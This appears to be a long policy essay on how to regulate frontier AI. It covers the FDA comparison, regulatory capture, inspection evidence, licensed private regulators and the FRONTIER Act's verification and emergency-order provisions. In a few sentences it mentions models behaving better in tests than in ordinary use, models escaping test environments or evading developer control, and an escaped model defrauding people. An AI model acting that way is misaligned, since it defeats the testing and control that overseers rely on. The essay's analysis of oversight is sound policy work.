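CAISI, the federal body that evaluated DeepSeek's models, also tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It can publish damaging results, but it has no power of its own to demand access, impose a fine or stop a release. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of a system of private audits, but would not let it veto releases.

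Even without such a veto, the government has forced a model off the market. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how, after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions, after private negotiations.

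Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of this kind, but his criticism should also worry people who want stricter rules. The government had published no standard for what made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and it justified the controls with verbal evidence. Other developers learned that they could lose a product but not how to avoid it, and an unpredictable penalty does little to encourage any particular safety measure.

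### The case for approval before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The usual model is the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

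A fine would have come too late for those children, and the case for requiring approval first is even stronger for AI disasters that no company could pay for. Approval also makes companies run more tests, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would need to satisfy themselves. A drug company earns much of its profit from new products, so it has to stay on good terms with the regulator, however rich it already is. This incentive could be powerful for frontier developers, who release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

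The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, adds that such regulation can benefit the industry by stopping one reckless company from damaging the whole market's reputation. The idea has gained unexpected supporters. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the proposed treatment of frontier models to drug approval. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led even fairly laissez-faire officials and think tanks to consider requiring approval.

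### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, has been cautious about using it as a model for regulating frontier AI. He and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet.

A drug stays the same after approval, but developers and their customers can retrain an AI model on new examples or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator that approved models would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. If it required approval for every change, it would receive more applications than it could review, but if it required approval only for new models, it could miss much of the risk.

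AI models are also harder to test than drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and trials with enough patients let them estimate how often it occurs. Nobody can run a similar trial to estimate the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

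A regulator would also have to decide when approval should happen. A failed drug harms no one if it stays on the shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model, and the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing. To prevent these harms, a regulator would have to control testing conditions and perhaps require permission before a large training run. It would also need to find developers who trained without permission. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the enormous computing power needed for training could reveal them.

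Approval can also create false confidence about what happens afterwards. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. One review of drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments (31%). A government that approved AI models would need to keep checking them and enforce any conditions it attached.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that these problems can be solved, since drug regulation developed alongside the science of testing drugs. To start building the missing knowledge about AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government write detailed catastrophe scenarios each year and have insurers estimate the losses, as the U.S. Treasury already does for terrorism. The estimates would help regulators decide which dangers deserve the most attention, but they wouldn't show whether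 a particular model was safe to release.

Londoño's objections are more political. He expects an approval agency to suffer regulatory capture, punish companies the government dislikes, and leave developers unsure what the law requires. He still thinks formal approval would have some advantages over the White House's handling of Fable, because a law passed by Congress could require published reasons and a right of appeal. Most of his concerns also apply to orders that block or withdraw a model, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Under approval, however, the developer has to prove its case before every release, while an emergency order requires the government to act first. If most models are harmless, emergency orders cause much less delay, but they need an agency that can recognise the exceptions in time.

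### How agencies get captured

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule can be worth a great deal to each company in an industry, while its cost is spread so thinly over the public that few people object. The companies therefore organise and lobby, and regulation tends to serve them. As evidence, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways faced less competition from trucks.

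Officials may also go easy on companies that could later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had, if anything, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed employers how skilled they were. The temptation to be lenient could be unusually strong in AI, because developers pay far more than governments and recruit from the same small group of experts.

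There is still little research on regulatory capture in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider, and nine described companies managing the information policymakers receive. These are informed impressions and can't establish how much company influence changed any law.

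Carpenter and the historian David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people diagnose capture too readily, since a decision that pleases an industry may also be the right one. To show capture, a critic should explain what the public interest required, demonstrate that policy moved away from it, and trace the change to the industry's efforts. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Much of the evidence against agencies is about weak capture, which is a reason to improve an agency rather than abolish it.

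An agency's design seems to affect how strict it is. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they judge the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. It linked the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and found no support for the theory that officials were courting future employers. Regulators in California might face similar pressure to be lenient, because several leading AI developers are based there.

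Common remedies for regulatory capture include a waiting period before officials can join companies they oversaw, and a requirement that the regulator publish reasons for its decisions. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in negotiations. Funding is a harder problem. The AI Now Institute has ethical concerns about funding tests with fees from the companies being tested, but an agency funded by the legislature can lose its budget when its decisions become unpopular.

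### Whether agencies can know enough

Even honest officials may lack the expertise to check a developer's claims. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at American government agencies. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, since those examiners cover thousands of banks and only a few companies build frontier models. But each AI evaluator has more to find out, because banks send regulators hundreds of standard figures every quarter, while frontier developers disclose much less and in no consistent form.

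Governments lack expertise at least partly because they lack money and legal access. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek shows that a government body can test a model's safeguards and get a clear result. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and Article 92 lets it use outside experts. It is less clear that a government could recruit enough people to examine a developer's most advanced internal systems, because the necessary knowledge may exist only inside the company.

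### What inspections achieve

The best evidence that ordinary government inspection can work comes from workplaces in California. Inspectors usually go where there is already trouble, which makes the effect of an inspection hard to isolate. But the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

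Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers estimated that an average inspection saved roughly $355,000 in medical costs and lost wages. They found no detectable effect on employment, sales or the companies' survival. The safety result is better than the one Levine and Toffel had found for ISO 9001, a standard not designed mainly for safety.

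A later study of federal inspections, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), also used random selection. It found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The agency could have prevented many more by using better predictions of where injuries would occur to choose which workplaces to inspect.

More frequent inspections don't always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in India that doubled the rate of inspection at a group of polluting factories but improved compliance only slightly. The added inspections were random, and found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections that officials had targeted using their own knowledge. An agency with 36 evaluators has even more reason to choose its targets well,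 and reports from whistleblowers and downstream companies could help it do so.

Publicity can extend the effect of each inspection. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases that the federal workplace safety agency issued about serious violators. One press release improved compliance at other nearby workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have. Publicity may also influence frontier developers, because they compete for customers and staff who care about a developer's reputation.

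The California inspectors were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, and insurance claims showed whether injuries fell afterwards. AI evaluators lack these advantages. Frontier AI has no comparable injury rate, particularly for disasters that have never happened. An AI inspector can more easily check whether a developer has secured its test environment, run the evaluations it promised and reported its incidents than judge whether a new model is safe, and those checks are much more like workplace inspection.

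## Regulatory markets: the theory of licensed, competing private regulators

A government that can't hire enough experts to inspect AI developers could license private firms to do it. Clark and Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Jack Clark was at OpenAI. They revised the proposal in 2023 and 2026 but kept its basic design.

### How the market would work for drones

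Their main example is commercial drones that use AI to interpret what their cameras see. Attackers can fool this kind of AI with small changes to an image. In one experiment, researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and an image-recognition model classified it as a gibbon with near certainty.

The government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on drones in use. Private firms would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. The law would require every drone company to hire a licensed firm as its regulator. That firm might inspect how the company trains its models, or test them against a secret collection of attacks. The government would audit the private regulators by collecting data on their results and perhaps by attacking the drones itself. If too many attacks succeeded, the government could add conditions to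 a regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Training a drone's model to resist attacks is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job, so a regulator that found a cheaper method would win customers. To keep the market competitive, the government could cap each regulator's share and make regulators hand over test results when a customer switches. Regulators could also work across borders if one city accepted licences issued by another. The outcome required of all regulators is meant to stop them from competing on leniency, but this works only if the government can measure that outcome.

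### The two problems it is meant to solve

The first problem is the technical deficit, the lack of exact tests for AI. Clark and Hadfield think developing such tests will take private money. In 2017 the U.S. National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development alone. If regulation were a profitable business, safety researchers might leave AI companies to start private regulators.

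The second is the democratic deficit, which arises when industry fills the gap itself. Hadfield and Clark accept that engineers can set some standards with little input from voters. In 1836, a private institute in Philadelphia wrote safety standards for steam boilers, and everyone agreed on the goal of preventing boiler explosions on riverboats. People disagree much more about what makes an AI system biased. An international standards body published a list of statistical measures of bias in 2021, but choosing between them is partly political. In a regulatory market, the government would make the political choice and private regulators would work out how to implement it.

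The two may be hard to separate. If the government specifies only the rate of successful attacks on drones, private regulators decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. The government could specify that as well, but it would need more of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. A regulatory market gives both jobs to independent firms and makes them answer to the government for the results. It also differs from the model of FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. A body of this kind writes binding rules for a whole industry, so it has no competitors. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, supports a similar body for AI, and Google has proposed its own version.

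A private regulator chooses its own methods and can lose its licence if they don't work. An ordinary certifier checks a company against a standard someone else wrote. It has done its job if the company meets that standard, even if the company's product still causes harm.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and to audit participating developers once a year. Certified developers would receive a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when someone else misuses their models. They would lose this protection if they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The safe harbour also wouldn't cover a developer's own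 use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient body, since a disaster at one of its other customers could lead the commission to revoke its licence.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, and he argues that almost any human action is a foreseeable use of a machine that can think. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first AI safety standards.

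The main objection is that a developer protected from liability has less reason to look for dangers that the standard doesn't mention. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion misuse disaster by one percentage point. If the developer is liable for the damage, the safeguard saves it $50 million on average and is worth buying. With full protection from liability, that saving disappears. The developer may still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, but that incentive is weaker when the victims aren't its customers.

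Ball's paper offers a compromise for harms above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. The law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let victims try to prove otherwise. If they succeeded half the time, the safeguard in the example would save $25 million and still be worth buying. Full protection below the threshold would still weaken the incentive to prevent smaller harms, so where the threshold is set matters a great deal. *Putting Private Governance Into Action*, an article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a broader shield that covers all tort liability in a state.

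Another reply is that liability is a poor incentive to begin with. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that tort law is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. For example, a developer may avoid investigating a danger because doing so could create evidence that it knew about it. But Ramakrishnan proposes that government institutions or neutral experts investigate and reduce the risks in advance, which supports compulsory checks more than giving up liability in exchange for voluntary ones.

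Ball's plan also works only if developers fear lawsuits enough to join. An essay in The Dispatch points out that reforming liability law would be counterproductive, because developers would have less liability to escape by joining. OpenAI would probably benefit from the plan's protection, but its June 2026 proposal for a federal law opposes blanket safe harbours (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

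Hadfield would make verification voluntary for everyday risks, such as unreliable business software, but compulsory for catastrophic ones (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Compulsory verification would cover reckless developers, who might stay out of a voluntary scheme.

### A model of the regulators' incentives

Private regulators also need a reason to do their job well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to pay them.

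In their model, AI companies race for a large prize. An unsafe company works faster than a safe one by a factor of s, but has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs it the prize. Ignoring the small cost of safety measures, society is better off with safe companies when

(1 − p) × s < 1

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, society prefers safety whenever the risk of disaster is above about 33%. But without regulation, companies choose safety only when the risk is above about 78%, because a safe company usually loses to an unsafe rival. Regulation could help between these two levels, a range Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone.

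Each regulator decides whether to be thorough or cheap. A thorough regulator pays one extra unit and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a cheap one catches none. Companies that are caught must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave, so some are safe only when their regulator is thorough.

Under the first payment scheme, the government pays a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under the second, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's average profit under each scheme.

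| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, cheap regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, cheap regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, the cheap regulator always does better. A larger bounty could make it profitable to catch unsafe companies, but companies would then behave safely whenever their regulator was thorough, leaving it none to catch. The vigilant incentive solves this problem by paying regulators for deterrence. In the bottom row, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a cheap one loses it.

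Bova and colleagues then calculated what would happen over time if 50 companies and 50 regulators tended to copy whoever was doing best. Bounties made almost no difference. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to become thorough and made companies safer in the dilemma zone. Some regulators still became complacent, because when companies are always safe, a regulator that does less checking spends less and makes more money.

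Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that inspects companies directly and catches unsafe ones just as often. The government deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also slowed companies down when society would have preferred them to take the risk. The market overregulated less, because private regulators stopped investing where they couldn't change how companies behaved. But overregulation stops being an important concern in the model when outsiders bear enough of the harm. The market's main advantage in the model therefore largely disappears for the catastrophic risks that matter most in frontier AI. The case for the market then depends on private regulators being better than the government at finding problems, which the comparison doesn't test.

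Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what regulators miss, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one failure in ten, the incentives would work only if a regulator stood to lose more than ten times the extra cost of being thorough. A valuable licence could provide some of that incentive, because a regulator that lost it would also lose its future profits. Bova and colleagues don't model collusion, and they acknowledge that a developer might offer a regulator a larger reward for approval than any government payment.

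### Measuring outcomes when disasters are rare

A government can judge regulators by counting successful attacks on drones, but it can't wait for several AI-assisted pandemics to judge them. Suppose the customers of a good regulator have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while those of a bad one have a 1% chance. After five years, the good regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 95% chance, so their records would probably look identical despite the tenfold difference in annual risk.

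Hadfield and Clark suggest that a panel of experts could license firms to test frontier models for biological weapons risk. The panel would ask whether a firm's work justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make a biological weapon, and would make this requirement more precise as it gained experience. This is a sensible way to start, but the panel would mostly be judging the firms' methods, because it couldn't observe the outcome. Ball's commission would also begin by judging technical competence, and lawmakers could set numerical targets once there was more data on harm.

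More frequent events could provide some of that data. A government could record how often models escape from test environments, or hire people to attack models that a private regulator had approved. A single successful attack would show that the regulator had missed something, although a series of failed attacks wouldn't prove that the model was safe. This approach suits misuse better than loss of control, for which Khan says there is no accepted measurement. If the official measures left out an important danger, competition on cost would encourage private regulators to ignore it.

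Hadfield concedes in the Washington Examiner that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing. She sees this as a reason to create the market, since it would pay people to develop better tests. But the government would have to issue the first licences before those tests existed, so early licences would be weak evidence of a regulator's quality.

### Supervising the supervisors

Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. The government could compare information from several regulators, and each would have a reason to report rivals that cheated. But frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so licensing private regulators might not reduce the number of organisations the government has to supervise. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three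 developers, and that the government would still need its own technical experts.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when that supervision is weak. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Government investigators had already found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An independent private regulator wouldn't have answered to Boeing's managers, but an overworked government inspector could still have missed the regulator's mistakes.

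With credit rating agencies, the problem was partly legal. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over them in 2006 but prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Officials also couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many financial rules relied on the ratings. The government might similarly hesitate to revoke a private AI regulator's licence. If two such regulators served five frontier developers, revoking one licence could leave several developers with nobody to check their models.

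Clark and Hadfield find a more hopeful example in medical devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept audits by approved private organisations, and officials watch some audits to check the auditors' work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. This growth shows that companies will use such a system, but not that devices became safer. The governments also still do the hardest part of the work, which is deciding which standards the auditors apply.

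Legal regulation in England and Wales is closer to a true regulatory market. Under a 2007 law, a government-appointed board oversees several approved regulators of lawyers. In practice these regulators have competed little, because each covers a profession with its own training, and a solicitor can't easily become a barrister to get a better regulator. Clark and Hadfield found that the regulators had mostly kept their old methods. AI developers could switch more easily if regulators had to share test results, but developers would still have few regulators to choose from.

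### Should the state do the testing itself?

Khan questions why a government with so few developers to oversee should create a private testing industry. The United States uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. There are only about five frontier developers, and a government team might be quicker to set up than a private industry and harder to capture, since the developers wouldn't be paying it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also objects to letting developers choose their own checkers. Government testers could more easily use classified information about weapons, though Khan warns that agencies would first have to arrange clearances and ways of sharing it.

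Hadfield replies that simply giving CAISI more money to run tests won't work, because many of the tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access developers will give them. She believes licensing would attract the investment and talent to turn this work into an industry. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that most frontier AI safety expertise is inside the developers, and that independent verification would build more of it outside.

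Five customers may not be enough to support such an industry. If each paid $20 million a year, the market would bring in $100 million, the same as the annual budget that the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposes for CAISI. Several private regulators would have to share that money, and each would need its own experts and equipment. They could earn more by working in other countries or testing less advanced AI, but that work would do less to improve the tests for the most dangerous models.

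Private regulators could probably offer competitive salaries more easily than a government agency. Khan expects CAISI to be limited more by the cost of experts than by the cost of computing power. But both would recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making private regulators' staff sell such shares and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. A government agency would need similar rules.

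Public-interest organisations could also test frontier models, instead of a government laboratory or a commercial regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale, and recommends giving the work to public-interest organisations such as the research institute RAND. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes with stable funding. METR, by contrast, currently receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

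Hadfield's argument is more convincing about inventing tests than about running them. A government could pay several competing organisations to design tests and then use the best ones itself, which would keep some of the benefits of competition without letting AI developers choose who tests their models. The government would still need enough experts to recognise a good test. Khan accepts that private assessors may become more useful if the number of models grows, especially if governments also want to test models that developers use only internally.

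## Regulatory markets in bills and laws: the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of Hadfield and Clark's theory into federal law. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a private verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

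### From the June draft to the December revision

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that the two sponsors released in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. The draft also covered subjects such as job training and fraud. Its most controversial part was the three-year override of state laws. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier AI provisions in response to comments, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

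The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects than the draft, but the override has no end date. It adds help with cyber weapons to the dangers that count as catastrophic and drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers against retaliation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident. But an employee who knew the company was misleading its verifier could not use that channel unless an incident had already happened, and would have no new protection against being fired.

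The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees, and its legislative record showed no further action as of 9 September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills may have moved faster, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

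By early December Trahan had released a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. It still relies on IVOs but leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

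### Which developers and which risks

H.R. 9925 divides frontier developers into three groups. The dollar amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
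| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an IVO |

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's actual practices are good enough. The IVO's check addresses the main weakness of California's law, which lets a developer protect itself by promising little.

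A company counts as a very large developer only if it meets both financial thresholds. One that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion wouldn't need an IVO, however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

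As in California's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. H.R. 9925 counts only risks that are foreseeable and material. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- It gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
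- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A thousand separate AI frauds that together cost $2 billion wouldn't count, because no single incident would be large enough. A stock market crash wouldn't count either, because the bill excludes losses in share value.

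### Weighing benefits against risk

The IVO has to decide whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under H.R. 9925, the level is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The June draft had almost the same test. If a model could cause only one kind of disaster, with probability p and harm H, and its expected benefits were B, it would pass when

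p × H < B

Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of disaster is below 5%. At 4%, the expected harm is $40 billion, so the developer has done enough.

If the developer could halve that probability with a $20 million safeguard, expected harm would fall by $20 billion, a thousand times the safeguard's cost. The test still wouldn't require the safeguard, because the model would already have passed without it. A better test would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, as courts often ask in negligence cases. The bill's test also permits more risk from more useful models, even when the people who benefit are not the people in danger.

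Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to do the calculation, so the IVO would have to rely largely on its own judgement. The Commerce Department could limit this discretion, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for assessments. For example, it could require IVOs to identify cheap safeguards that a developer had rejected.

### From licence to assessment

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep the tests up to date and make developers correct problems. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if they found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on these decisions, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed for biological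 weapons.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes this rule-making power as narrow, but the rules would settle several of the hardest questions, including what counts as independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries. The July bill also provides no budget for the office, and the registration fees the office charges developers are meant to cover only the cost of registration.

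Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for customers gets its licence. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the first such IVO got its licence that October, these developers could wait until October 2028 to hire one. The first assessment report might not arrive until spring 2029.

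Once hired, the IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff, and access to the developer's systems. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which the EU's rules may exempt.

The IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide bad findings from the government. If the IVO finished a report on 1 March, the developer would have 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the IVO how it had responded or planned to respond to each recommendation. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send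 the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, its safety framework and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

A developer could release several models in the six months between reports, so the IVO would have to monitor the developer continuously and report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would let the government check the IVOs' work without running every test itself, though it would need enough expertise to know which findings to doubt.

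### What happens when a developer fails

A developer that failed to hire an IVO, refused it access, missed a deadline or misled the government could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so refusing access for a year could cost up to $365 million. The U.S. Attorney General could bring the case, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. The same maximum would apply to a developer that broke its own safety framework.

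But the bill doesn't list a bad assessment as a violation. If the IVO found a serious weakness and the developer proposed an inadequate solution, the IVO could say so in its opinion, and the government and the public would learn of it. The developer would not automatically owe a penalty or have to withdraw the model. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules about when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could force the developer to fix the weakness. Without them, an IVO would have much less power than the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's theory, who can impose requirements on their customers.

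The law would be much tougher in an emergency, when the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If an IVO decided that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral. An emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so that a developer couldn't avoid the order by making a copy.

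The first order would be provisional and could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. The developer could request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days and require written reasons, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger remained. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating either kind of order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

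These procedures would address much of Londoño's criticism of how the White House handled Claude Fable. The Secretary would have to explain what made the model dangerous and what the developer had to do to get the order lifted. The bill would also bar officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president might still restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason, such as competition with China.

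The bill would give the Secretary a lot of discretion. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of disaster. Read literally, the definition could cover any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster was unlikely and years away. Courts might read it more narrowly, but they generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it.

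The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods, or verified models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could defend itself against the last charge by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out.

This resembles the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model, because the IVO loses money when it misses something. It also gives the IVO a reason to list every problem it can think of. A report with 80 recommendations would protect the IVO's licence but might make the three important ones hard to find.

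### Who hires the IVO, and who can sue it

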